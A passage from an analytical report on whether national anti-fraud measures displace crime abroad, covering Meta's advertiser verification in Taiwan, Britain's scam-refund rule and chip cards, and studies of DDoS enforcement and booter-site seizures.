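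Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% worldwide in a year. That may reflect real progress, but it doesn't rule out scam ads moving from Taiwan to other countries. Taiwan brings in only about 1% of Meta's revenue, so the worldwide total could halve even if every scam ad blocked there reappeared elsewhere. Stone also said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". A fall of at most 29% is consistent with that view.

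### Why Taiwan's official figures are so much larger

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96% in a year and ads that impersonate people by 94%. By June 2026, the ministry put the declines at 99% and 98%. Both pairs of figures are compatible with Meta's 29%.

One reason is that the two figures cover different ads. The ministry counts only investment and impersonation scams, both of which it has targeted intensively, while Meta's figure is for scam ads in general. If those two types made up 30% of all scam ads in Taiwan, a 96% fall in them would reduce the total by 29% even if the number of other scam ads stayed the same.

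Meta and the authorities may not agree on what a scam is. In autumn 2024 Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's residents. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules, and that the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The examples Meta did not act on included offers of 80% off a fashion brand and promotions for fake concert tickets. A test that used Meta's definition could miss such ads both before and after verification.

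The periods differ too. Meta measured the immediate change, whereas the ministry's 2026 figures compare an average week in June with the worst week of 2024, which makes the drop look larger than a comparison with an average week of 2024 would. The ministry's figures also reflect other measures in place over that time. Taiwan had been scanning platforms for scam ads since December 2023, and in September 2024 it opened a website where the public can report them. Meta introduced facial recognition to catch ads that misuse celebrities' faces.

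If both figures describe the same ads, verification would have left 71 of every 100, and the other measures would have had to remove another 67 to reach the ministry's 96%. The timing also suggests that verification was only part of the cause. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* (2025) reports that the ministry announced a decline in December 2024, before the duty took effect. Meta may have begun its checks by then, however. The Taipei Times reported that in June 2025 the ministry said fake celebrity ads had fallen from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000, and credited its AI scanning.

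Other Taiwanese counts show different trends. The financial regulator runs its own reporting scheme with Meta and Google, which Chen (2025) covered for the financial news site Anue. Meta publishes the number of scam ads it removes, and the police publish cases and losses on a public dashboard.

| Indicator in Taiwan | Who counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious investment ads | Digital ministry | Peak week of 2024 to June 2026 | −99% |
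| Impersonation ads | Digital ministry | Peak week of 2024 to June 2026 | −98% |
| Scam-ad reports to Meta and Google | Financial regulator | January–May 2024 to January–May 2025 | +7% |
| Scam ads removed per month | Meta | March 2024–December 2025 to January–mid-July 2026 | about +35% |
| Telecom and online fraud cases | Police | August 2024 to July 2026 | −43% |
| Losses to telecom and online fraud | Police | August 2024 to July 2026 | −71% |

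Both increases could have happened without any growth in fraud, because a regulator that looks harder will report more ads and a better filter will remove more. But Meta's removals suggest that scammers are still trying to reach Taiwan. From January to mid-July 2026, Meta took down 3.1 million scam ads there, or roughly 110,000 a week, though many may have been variants of the same ad. The ministry's scans, which look for ads that have got through, found only about 1,000 a week in its two categories.

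Losses are the most useful row because they measure harm and do not depend on who searches for ads. They fell by 71%. Losses to fake investments fell by a similar proportion, according to mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan!* (the headline figure is a mistranslation of 7.8 million). These falls are large enough that the improvement in Taiwan looks real. But the police figures compare two single months and also reflect changes at banks and telephone companies, so they can't show how much of the fall verification caused. The denominator of the leakage formula is therefore uncertain, as well as the numerator.

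### Fraud that stayed in Taiwan

Some scammers adapted without leaving the country. King of Computer Media reported police figures from August 2026 showing that cases involving online posts and simple one-page shopping sites had risen by 56% and losses from them by 733%, which implies that the average loss per case grew more than fivefold. Overall losses still fell. The outlet gives no amounts, so losses from these cases may have risen from a low base.

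Many of these scams begin with an ordinary Threads post offering cheap farm produce or fan merchandise. Users do not have to pass the advertiser identity check to publish such posts. Taiwan's Anti-Fraud Command Center complained in May 2026 that Meta's platforms had featured in more than 14,000 fraud cases since January, with losses of NT$1.36 billion (about $45 million). It demanded that Meta change its algorithms, according to the news site AI News NQ Analysis (2026). Meta says it has suspended more than 7,900 Threads users since June.

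Scammers also reach victims without buying ads. In December 2024 Meta's staff estimated that its users worldwide encountered 15 billion scam ads a day and 22 billion scam attempts that involved no paid ad, such as fake dating profiles and listings on Facebook Marketplace. A rule that covers only ads does not stop scammers from reaching people in Taiwan in these other ways.

Singapore seems to have had a similar experience, though the evidence is thinner. Its Ministry of Home Affairs told Reuters in late 2025 that Meta's products had "persistently been the most common platforms used by scammers". The government evidently considered the remaining problem serious, and the ministry said it would broaden its verification measures. However, the complaint covered all scams on those platforms, so it does not show that verification failed to reduce scam ads.

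### How search results improved in Japan

Japan considered a verification rule in 2024, after a surge of investment scams and AI-made celebrity endorsements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff noticed that Japanese officials were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. The staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

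Within a few months, the team reported finding fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, and none on the last four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a ruling-party legislator, told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the rule that Meta had feared.

Stone told Reuters that the practice was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He wrote that fewer scam ads in the search results meant fewer on the platform. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater". Stone is right that the number of scam ads falls, but the search results can greatly overstate the fall. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the officials' usual searches find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes 950 of those, the officials see a fall of 95%, while the number on the platform has fallen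 by only 9.5%.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs may face a milder version of this problem even if nobody is trying to mislead it. In September 2026, it explained that it passes the fraud patterns it detects to the platforms, which use them to train their filters. This is sensible, but it means the filters will be best at catching the kinds of ads the ministry already looks for, so the ministry's count could fall faster than the total number of scam ads. The drop in police-recorded losses is reassuring because removing an ad from search results doesn't remove its victims from police records.

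The Japanese episode also makes leakage harder to detect. An outside researcher tracing Taiwan's blocked ads would naturally search the Ad Library for them in other countries. Meta extended its method to the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand, with lists of search terms for each country that "mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hides the ads Meta has already removed. If the researcher found no increase, it might be because no ads had moved there or because Meta had deleted the ones that were easiest to find.

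### Why Meta did not verify advertisers everywhere

Meta's staff wrote that unless verification was "enforced globally", the company would be relocating scams more than fighting them. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that it would lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue from advertisers who were not verified. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be up to $7.9 billion a year.

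A rule in one country costs Meta much less than a universal rule would, because the company still earns money in other countries from many of the advertisers it blocks in the first. This gives a platform a financial reason to prefer a patchwork of national rules. That incentive works against the public interest, because a universal rule would prevent blocked advertisers from shifting their ads to other countries.

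That advantage may not last. Briefing notes for Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that if enforcement in one country made fraud worse in others, regulators in those countries were likely to crack down too. Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes. In November 2024 staff argued for announcing a plan to verify all advertisers, partly so that Meta could set its own timetable and definitions. They planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it after the leadership changed its mind.

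Meta chose to accept universal verification only where the law requires it, an approach the documents call "reactive only." Staff had an internal "playbook" for delaying such laws. About a year before a rule was likely, they were to offer regulators a voluntary scheme and ask for time to let it work. Six months later they were to verify "new and risky" advertisers, and if universal verification became mandatory anyway, they were to seek an extension. In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped regulators write a voluntary anti-scam charter in place of rules that would have required verification of financial advertisers. A lobbyist told colleagues that the final text contained no new commitments.

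Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that 70% of its revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified. The documents put that share at 55% in 2024. Growth in the share should reduce leakage, because advertisers who cannot pass verification would have fewer countries to move to. But the share can rise quickly when a few large companies verify, while scammers often use new and small accounts. According to an internal analysis from 2022, 70% of new advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or poor-quality products.

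National rules may also shift harm to other countries by changing Meta's priorities, even if no scammers move. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives adopted a plan to focus anti-scam work on countries where they feared regulation soon. If the number of investigators is fixed, assigning more of them to one country leaves fewer for the others. Stone disputed that Meta acts only under pressure, and Reuters reports no figures on how the company divides its staff between countries.

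Action against the advertisers themselves can avoid this trade-off. In the second half of 2024, a Meta team that targeted fraud by Chinese advertisers cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese revenue. These ads had been reaching people in many countries, so having fewer of them could benefit all those countries, though some advertisers may have switched to accounts outside China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure.

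The briefing notes predicted a regulatory reaction, and some of it has since come. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025, citing the Reuters stories, and Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations. A year later, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against the company that referred to "millions of these deceptive advertisements", according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026). Some of those ads may have been blocked in Taiwan first, but only Meta has the data to trace them.

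## Fraud statistics after national payment and card rules

Meta could see which ads moved when a country blocked them, but not how much money people then lost. Bank records show those losses, and they are useful here because two payment reforms applied only within national borders. Since October 2024, Britain has made banks refund victims of some scams, but only when the money went to another British account. Chip cards, which are hard to copy, replaced magnetic stripes in some countries years before others. For both reforms, British statistics separate domestic from foreign payments. Losses through foreign accounts more than doubled around the time of the refund rule, although the victims were still in Britain.

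### Britain's refund rule

The rule covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending a bank transfer. Before it took effect, most large banks followed a voluntary refund code. Members of the code refunded 68% of these losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). Since 7 October 2024 refunds have been compulsory, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. In June 2026 Britain was still the only country with such a rule, Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters.

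Refunding a victim takes nothing from the scammer, so the rule reduces fraud only if it gives banks a reason to stop the payment. That reason was newest for receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing under the old code. Many banks began to watch incoming money more closely. This made British accounts riskier for scammers, who can't tell which payments a British bank will check. Accounts in other countries stayed outside the rule, and scammers can easily tell whether an account is British.

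Some payments within Britain are also exempt. They include transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between customers of the same bank, and payments through Bacs, a system used mainly for salaries and bills.

### Payments to foreign accounts

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, divides these losses by payment type. Faster Payments handles most everyday transfers, and CHAPS handles very large ones.

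| Type of payment | Under the rule? | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments | Mostly | £380.2m | £384.2m | £460.9m |
| CHAPS | Mostly | £23.1m | £15.9m | £17.6m |
| International | No | £25.9m | £49.9m | £69.6m |
| Bacs | No | £27.9m | £27.2m | £19.1m |
| Within one bank | No | £2.6m | £6.7m | £9.2m |
| All | | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
| International share | | 5.6% | 10.3% | 12.1% |

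The international share had stayed between 4.9% and 5.6% from 2020 to 2023, so the expected shift does appear. The number of international payments grew faster than the losses, from 3,302 in 2023 to 12,312 in 2025.

The increase only partly matches the timing of the rule. Of the £43.7 million increase, £24 million came in 2024, when the rule was in force for only the last twelve weeks. UK Finance also dates each case by when the bank closed it, so many of the 2024 cases must have begun even earlier. Banks may have caused some of this early rise by tightening their checks before the deadline, since the PSR had published the final rules in December 2023. But the early rise is also consistent with the rule having had little effect on the increase.

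One rival explanation is that people were sending more money abroad. Frontier Economics found no robust data on consumers' international payments in 2024 and 2025, so nobody can check this directly. But to explain the whole increase, those payments would have had to reach 2.7 times their 2023 level within two years, which seems unlikely.

Better reporting does not convincingly explain the rise in international losses either. The rule does not cover people who paid a foreign account, and in a January 2025 survey only 24% of consumers knew about it. If victims had become more willing to report fraud in general, domestic claims should have grown about as fast as international ones. But losses through Faster Payments rose by 21% over the two years, while losses through international payments rose by 169%.

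The growth of investment scams could explain more of the rise. Losses to these scams doubled from £107.8 million in 2023 to £221.5 million in 2025, but UK Finance does not say how many of the international payments were for fake investments. If all of them were, growth at the same rate would have raised international losses to about £53 million. They actually reached £69.6 million, which leaves about £16 million unexplained even on that generous assumption. The consumer group Which? saw the rise in same-bank and international transfers as a sign of increasingly sophisticated AI-driven scams, but UK Finance's figures do not show whether scammers used AI.

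### Did fraud fall at home?

A shift of fraud abroad matters for the leakage rate only if the rule reduced fraud at home, and the two main sources differ on whether fraud fell. UK Finance's fraud total, excluding international payments, rose by £73 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics found that domestic scams on consumers fell by coincidentally the same amount, £73 million, each year.

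The figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim sent the money. If someone paid into a fake investment in early 2024 and discovered the fraud in 2025, UK Finance's figures show the loss after the rule took effect, even though the payment came before it. The payment date is therefore better for judging the rule.

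But counting scams by payment date understates recent fraud, because some victims haven't yet noticed it. Frontier Economics therefore counted only scams that victims reported within six months of payment. It compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025, adjusted for the yearly summer peak, and found a fall of 21%. Different assumptions about when banks began preparing for the rule give falls of £66 million to £84 million a year.

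UK Finance (2026) objected that this method misses slow frauds such as romance and investment scams, which are growing quickly in its own data. The six-month window captured 80% of the known losses from 2023. If total losses had not fallen after the rule, that share would have had to drop to about 63%. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a shift towards slower scams could account for part of the measured 21% fall.

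The pattern across banks suggests that the rule had an effect. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Other measures may also have helped, such as a legal change on 30 October 2024 that gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments.

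### How much of the fall reappeared abroad

Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses through foreign accounts rose by £39 million, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise and all of the £73 million fall, losses equal to 53% of the fall shifted to payments abroad. The table shows how this percentage depends on how much of the rise and the fall the rule caused.

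| Assumption | Fall in domestic losses | Rise through foreign accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule caused both changes in full | £73m | £39m | 53% |
| Scams not yet reported fell as much as the others | £91m | £39m | 43% |
| The rule caused only the rise from 2024 to 2025 | £73m | £19m | 26% |
| Foreign losses would have grown as fast as investment scams anyway | £73m | £17m | 23% |
| The rule caused only half of the domestic fall | £37m | £39m | 107% |

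These ratios measure adaptation rather than leakage, because both columns count British victims and only the scammer's bank account moved. They indicate how far the change of account may have offset the rule's benefit to British residents, but not whether anyone in another country lost more.

The true ratio could also lie outside the table's range. Domestic losses are recorded by the date of payment, but international losses are recorded by the date the bank closed the case, so some recent international losses are still missing. The £39 million figure is based on the assumption that consumers account for the same share of international losses as of all losses. The checks that banks introduced for domestic transfers may also have stopped some international ones, which would hide part of any shift.

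Whether the rule was worth its cost depends heavily on how much fraud it diverted. Frontier Economics puts banks' extra spending on prevention and administration at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If it also counts the likely fall in unreported scams and attributes the whole foreign increase to the rule, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. The firm still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

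Diversion is worse for victims than the totals suggest. People who pay a foreign account are much less likely to get their money back, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. Banks would have refunded more than half of the £73 million of prevented scams under the old refund rates, so prevention saved victims only £34 million. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase abroad and banks refunded none of it, victims lost slightly more from diversion than they gained from prevention. They would still be better off overall, but only because refunds on the remaining domestic scams rose by about £39 million a year.

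The PSR acknowledges that "criminals are adapting", but its dashboard can't track this shift because it excludes international payments. The PSR planned a formal consultation on the rules for December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

### Changes of method inside Britain

Scammers also changed their methods in ways that didn't involve foreign accounts. Some firms told Frontier Economics that after banks tightened their checks on large transfers, scammers asked victims for several smaller payments instead. The average number of payments per claim rose from 1.7 to 2 in July 2025. Fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank increased more than tenfold in two years, to 17,959, though they added only £6.6 million to losses.

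Cryptocurrency involves much more money. Frontier Economics estimates that scam payments to exchanges rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. These payments began rising before the PSR had settled the rule, rose faster while banks were preparing for it and fell slightly once it took effect, so the rule can't be the whole cause of the increase. Much of the money is already in the domestic totals because the victim first makes an ordinary transfer to the exchange, but the coins may then go to a scammer anywhere in the world. The international row therefore understates how much stolen money leaves Britain.

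The evidence gives mixed support to what people in the industry told Frontier Economics, that curbing fraud in one place pushes it into another. Losses through Bacs payments fell by almost a third, even though these payments are also exempt from the rule. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which criminals use someone's card or account without permission, were £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025. If scammers had moved into it in large numbers, something else must have offset the increase.

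### Chip cards and the countries without them

A magnetic stripe presents the same data at every payment, so a copy works as well as the original, whereas a chip produces a new code each time. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s. In the United States, the big card networks did not make shops without chip readers bear the cost of counterfeit cards until October 2015.

For years, criminals could get around the chip on British cards by withdrawing the money abroad. They attached a device to a British cash machine to read the magnetic stripe, which cards still carried, and filmed the customer typing the PIN. They then copied the card and used it in a country whose machines didn't yet check for a chip. The cardholder and the bank that bore the loss were both British, so here too the change was in where criminals collected the money.

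UK Finance attributes the decline in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to the introduction of chip cards in Britain and their later spread around the world. Its current series starts in 2016, about a decade after the change in Britain, so it can't be used to measure how much fraud initially moved abroad or to calculate a leakage rate. It does show how losses changed as more countries adopted chips. The table breaks down total losses on British cards, first by method and then by where criminals used the cards.

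| Losses on British cards | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £12.8m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases (online, phone or post) | £432.3m | £470.2m | £423.5m |
| Other methods | £148.8m | £137.7m | £166.6m |
| Used in Britain | £417.9m | £449.9m | £445.1m |
| Used abroad | £200.1m | £170.7m | £149.8m |

Counterfeit losses fell by 87%. Three-quarters of the fall came before 2020, so the pandemic, which kept travellers at home, isn't the main reason. Losses abroad fell by 25% while those in Britain rose by 7%. We would expect this if the chip had pushed counterfeiters towards a shrinking group of countries. As chip coverage grew, they had fewer places to use counterfeit cards, and the fraud largely disappeared.

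A drop in counterfeiting explains only part of the decline abroad, because losses abroad fell by £50 million while total counterfeit losses fell by only £32 million. A drop in purchases from foreign websites with stolen card details may account for some of the difference.

Chips may also have led criminals to switch from copying cards to using card numbers online, which doesn't require going abroad. Remote purchases already made up 70% of losses in 2016, so most of any such shift must have happened earlier, and the later figures show little sign of one. From 2016 to 2018, remote-purchase losses rose by £74 million while counterfeit losses fell by only £21 million, so displaced counterfeiters can't explain most of the increase. From 2018 to 2023, both types of loss fell.

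The number of remote-purchase fraud cases, however, more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance says that one-time passcodes have reduced the loss per case, even though criminals often trick people into revealing the codes. The passcodes therefore seem to have limited how much criminals steal in each case, but not how often they steal.

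### Victims whom national statistics leave out

British data show when a British victim's money goes abroad, but they can't show that a scammer has given up on Britain and now targets Canadians, or that a gang has switched from copying British cards to copying American ones. A researcher would have to look for such displacement in other countries' statistics.

As with the ads blocked in Taiwan, the amounts would be too small to stand out there. Suppose scammers had made up the entire £73 million fall (about $98 million) by defrauding Americans. In 2025, Americans reported investment scam losses of $7.9 billion to the Federal Trade Commission, according to Group-IB, and $8.6 billion to the FBI. The difference between those totals is about seven times the $98 million.

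Revisions to fraud figures can also be large. The consumer group Which? reported total British fraud losses for 2024, including card fraud, as £1.17 billion, while UK Finance's 2026 report gives a figure of £1.23 billion. The difference of about £60 million is larger than the increase in losses through international payments since 2023. Many losses may also never reach the statistics, since 49% of the scam victims in the PSR's consumer survey had not tried to get their money back.

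A broad national programme like Taiwan's raises the same problem on a larger scale. Australians reported losing A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, more than a third of it to fake investments, according to Group-IB, citing the country's competition regulator. One year's total can't show whether Australia's measures worked, and even a long decline would show only that Australians were losing less. Neither Taiwan's figures nor Australia's include what the same groups took from people elsewhere.

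Banks' own records might better show whether fraud moved across borders. A foreign bank whose accounts once received money from British victims could check whether the same account holders later took money from people in other countries. This check would cover only scammers who kept their accounts, but it would link a change in one country to victims in another, which national totals cannot do.

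## Natural experiments in cybercrime enforcement

Researchers need records of victims in both countries to tell whether a crime has moved from one to the other. They have such records for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a server or home connection with more traffic than it can handle. Sensors around the internet log these attacks whether or not victims report them, and the target's address shows which country it is in. One study of a treaty against cybercrime found that attacks rose in countries that did not enforce it. There is little sign that later police actions against DDoS attacks pushed them abroad. After one of these actions, attacks fell even in Russia, where the police who carried it out had no authority.

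### A treaty that only some countries enforced

Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, studied the Budapest Convention, a treaty whose members outlaw the same computer crimes and help one another investigate them. They used attacks recorded on 177 days between 2004 and 2008 in 106 countries, 23 of which enforced the treaty during that period. They compared the change in the number of victims in countries that began enforcing the treaty with the change over the same days in countries that had not. They also allowed for each country's own trend, income, number of internet users and domestic cybercrime laws.

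Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by at least 11.8% on average. In countries that accepted the whole treaty, attacks fell by as much as 68.7%, according to HKUST, Hui's university in Hong Kong. Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, which exempt a country from particular provisions. Attacks did not fall in countries whose reservations concerned international cooperation, and countries that declined to preserve stored computer data for foreign investigators had more attacks than expected. Attackers therefore seem to have cared less about what the law prohibited than about whether police in different countries would cooperate.

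Posts that Hui and colleagues collected from a hacker forum fit this interpretation. One user recommended routing attacks through a foreign company, which would not have to reveal the attacker's address to the victim's police. Another, who lived in Eastern Europe and described the laws there as lax, asked whether anyone had extorted money from a business with DDoS attacks. Several others, however, thought the police would never bother with them wherever they were. The posts are selected examples, so they don't show how many attackers chose their targets by country.

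The number of victims rose in countries that did not enforce the treaty. To test whether enforcement elsewhere was the cause, Hui and colleagues calculated the share of each country's network connections that led to enforcing countries. Among non-enforcing countries, those with a larger share had more victims. The coefficient is 0.221 (standard error 0.067), so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The model uses logarithms, and the size of its coefficients implies that the share runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, a non-enforcing country with half its connections to enforcing countries had about 12% more victims than one with none.

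The relationship was reversed for enforcing countries. Their coefficient is 0.592 lower, at −0.371, so an enforcing country with half its connections to other enforcing countries had about 17% fewer victims than one with none. Treaty members seem to have protected one another while attackers turned to countries outside the treaty.

But in the same model, non-enforcing countries had fewer victims if they were closely connected to countries with domestic cybercrime laws (coefficient −0.123). Most enforcing countries had such laws too, since 20 of the 23 introduced some during the period. For a non-enforcing country with half its connections to countries that had both the treaty and their own laws, the combined effect is a rise of about 5% instead of 12%. This weakens the evidence for displacement.

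The two figures are percentages of different totals, so neither is a leakage rate. Suppose the enforcing countries had 1,000 victims a day and enforcement spared 118 of them. If the other countries also started with 1,000 a day, a 5% rise there would mean 50 more victims, for a leakage rate of 42%. If they started with 3,000, it would mean 150 more, for a rate of 127%.

### How displacement distorts the comparison

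Researchers often estimate the effect of a national measure using difference-in-differences. They take the change in fraud in the country that adopted the measure and subtract the change in a country that did not. The second country's change serves as an estimate of how fraud in the first would have changed without the measure. This works only if the measure doesn't affect the second country, so it fails when the measure displaces fraud there.

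In a hypothetical case, two countries each have 100 attacks a week. One adopts a measure, and attacks there fall to 80. The table shows the result the method gives if the measure also changes the number of attacks in the other country and nothing else changes.

| Effect on the other country | Country with the measure | Comparison country | Reported effect | Change in total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
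| None | 100 → 80 | 100 → 100 | −20 | −20 |
| Displacement | 100 → 80 | 100 → 110 | −30 | −10 |
| Diffusion of benefits | 100 → 80 | 100 → 90 | −10 | −30 |

With displacement, the method adds the 10 additional attacks abroad to the measure's estimated effect, giving a fall of 30 when the total fell by only 10. With diffusion of benefits, the estimate is a fall of 10 when the total fell by 30. A government that used these estimates to choose between the measures would rank them in the wrong order.

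Adding comparison countries solves only half of the problem. If the displaced attacks are spread evenly over n countries of the same size, and the researcher averages all of them, then

**reported fall = fall at home × (1 + leakage rate ÷ n)**

The leakage rate in the example is 50%. With ten comparison countries instead of one, each gains one attack and the estimated fall is 21, close to the true fall of 20 at home. But the worldwide fall is still 10, and a rise of one attack per country is easy to mistake for noise.

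Hui and colleagues report two estimates in their appendices that may show this bias. When they compared countries that began enforcing in 2006 with countries that never enforced, attacks fell by 44%. When they used only the 23 enforcing countries, comparing those that had started with those that had not yet done so, attacks fell by 16%. Displacement into the countries that never enforced would make the first figure too large. But the two estimates cover different countries and years, so the gap between them does not measure displacement. The 16% may also be too large, because attackers could have moved to countries that had not yet begun to enforce.

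The treaty's apparent effect grew with time, from a 19% fall in the first year of enforcement to a 67% fall in the fourth. Deterrence may have strengthened as police forces gained experience of working together. But the gap between enforcing and non-enforcing countries would also widen if attacks steadily moved to the non-enforcing ones, and HKUST reports that attacks there did increase.

A better design uses two comparison groups, a nearby one that offenders could easily move to and a distant one that they could not. If attacks stay at 100 in the distant group but rise from 100 to 110 in the nearby group, the increase is probably displacement, and the researcher can measure it separately. Gonzalez-Navarro could do this for car theft in Mexico because stolen cars have to travel by road. For online crime, it is harder to find a country that offenders could not easily move to. Language might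 have separated the two groups in a study of fraud before AI made translation cheap.

### Police ads for would-be attackers

Most DDoS attacks that researchers have studied since then come from "booters", websites that sell attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google ads saying that using booters was illegal. The ads targeted people in Britain aged 16 to 24 who searched for booters.

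Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, found that attacks on British targets stopped growing while the ads ran, with the slope of the trend falling from 2.9 to 0.1. Attacks on American targets, which the study uses as a proxy for the rest of the world, kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect vanished shortly after the ads ended, according to Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

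The growth abroad was probably a continuing trend rather than displacement. It had begun before the ads, and Collier and colleagues do not report that it sped up once the ads started. Most attackers also live in the same country as their victims, because gaming services tend to match players domestically. A British teenager who decides against attacking an opponent in Leeds has little reason to attack a stranger in Ohio instead.

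The ads also did not free any capacity that could be used elsewhere. Unlimited attacks cost around $20 a month, so a customer who wanted to attack an American target did not have to give up a British one. This fits the call-centre model, which predicts that harm moves only if a measure releases something scarce. The ads seem to have worked mainly by discouraging people who had not yet used a booter, which would explain why attacks levelled off but did not fall.

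It is less certain that the ads caused the change. In January 2018 Google displayed them about 12,700 times and people clicked on them 517 times. An officer at the National Crime Agency argued that seeing the agency's name at the top of the search results was enough. But *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) points out that the agency was also visiting young people at home to warn them, and the visits may have contributed to the change.

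Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns, which police ran in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and early 2022. They used difference-in-differences, comparing each campaign with whichever of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain had matching earlier trends. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during the second of two Dutch campaigns. The other five results, which ranged from a 27% fall in Denmark to a 14% rise in Finland, could easily have been due to chance.

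Displacement cannot explain these disappointing results. If the ads had pushed attacks into France or Germany, the comparison with those countries would have made the ads look more successful than they were. Diffusion of benefits could explain some of the results. In one booter's records, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, and the other attackers would not have seen the Dutch ads. If the ads cut attacks by people in the Netherlands by 30%, attacks on Dutch targets would fall by only about 14%, which this method would probably not detect. Attacks from the Netherlands on comparison countries such as Germany would also fall, making the ads look even less effective.

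The tests also had little statistical power, since each compared one country with three or four others and the number of attacks varied widely from week to week. Some later campaigns differed from the British one. The last campaign also targeted hacking and spyware, and Google suspended the Norwegian police's account for allegedly breaking its ad rules. So the seven tests give little support to the claim that such ads work, but they don't rule out a moderate effect.

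### Seizing services that attackers share

Police have also gone after the booters themselves. A single booter can sell attacks to customers in dozens of countries, so closing it might reduce attacks far from the country that acted. Collier and colleagues estimated how attack numbers changed in several countries after two interventions. In 2016, under pressure from American police, the forum Hackforums closed the section where booters advertised. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domain names and arrested three people.

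| Intervention | World | Britain | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackforums closes its booter section | −28% | −45% | −38% | −16% |
| FBI seizes 15 domains | −39% | −41% | −49% | No significant change |

Displacement would have appeared as a rise in attacks on Russian targets, and neither intervention produced one. The closure of the Hackforums section seems to have reduced these attacks, presumably because customers who found booters there were also attacking Russian targets. These estimates compare each country with its own earlier trend rather than with another country, so they avoid the bias of difference-in-differences, but they could still reflect other events that happened at the same time.

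Arrests without wider seizures had less effect. Collier and colleagues examined five campaigns of arrests, and three of them, totalling 38 arrests, had no measurable effect. When Dutch police arrested four people linked to Webstresser, then the most widely used booter, attacks fell by 25% worldwide but recovered after two weeks. Attacks in the Netherlands rose by 144%, probably as a protest against the police, so Dutch figures alone would give a misleading picture of the arrests' worldwide effect.

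The 2018 seizures reduced attacks on Americans without increasing attacks on victims in other countries, but they moved some of the supply of attacks beyond American jurisdiction. Most customers switched to a single large booter that the FBI had left alone, and it soon accounted for more than 60% of the attacks that booters reported. It was based outside the United States, which helped keep it out of the FBI's reach.

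### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

A larger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose the targets, tracked the booters, their customers and the number of attacks.

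Of the 48 booter sites in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually at a web address very similar to the old one. All 11 from the second wave came back, half of them within 42 hours. Customers were slower to return, and the new addresses attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had before the first wave.

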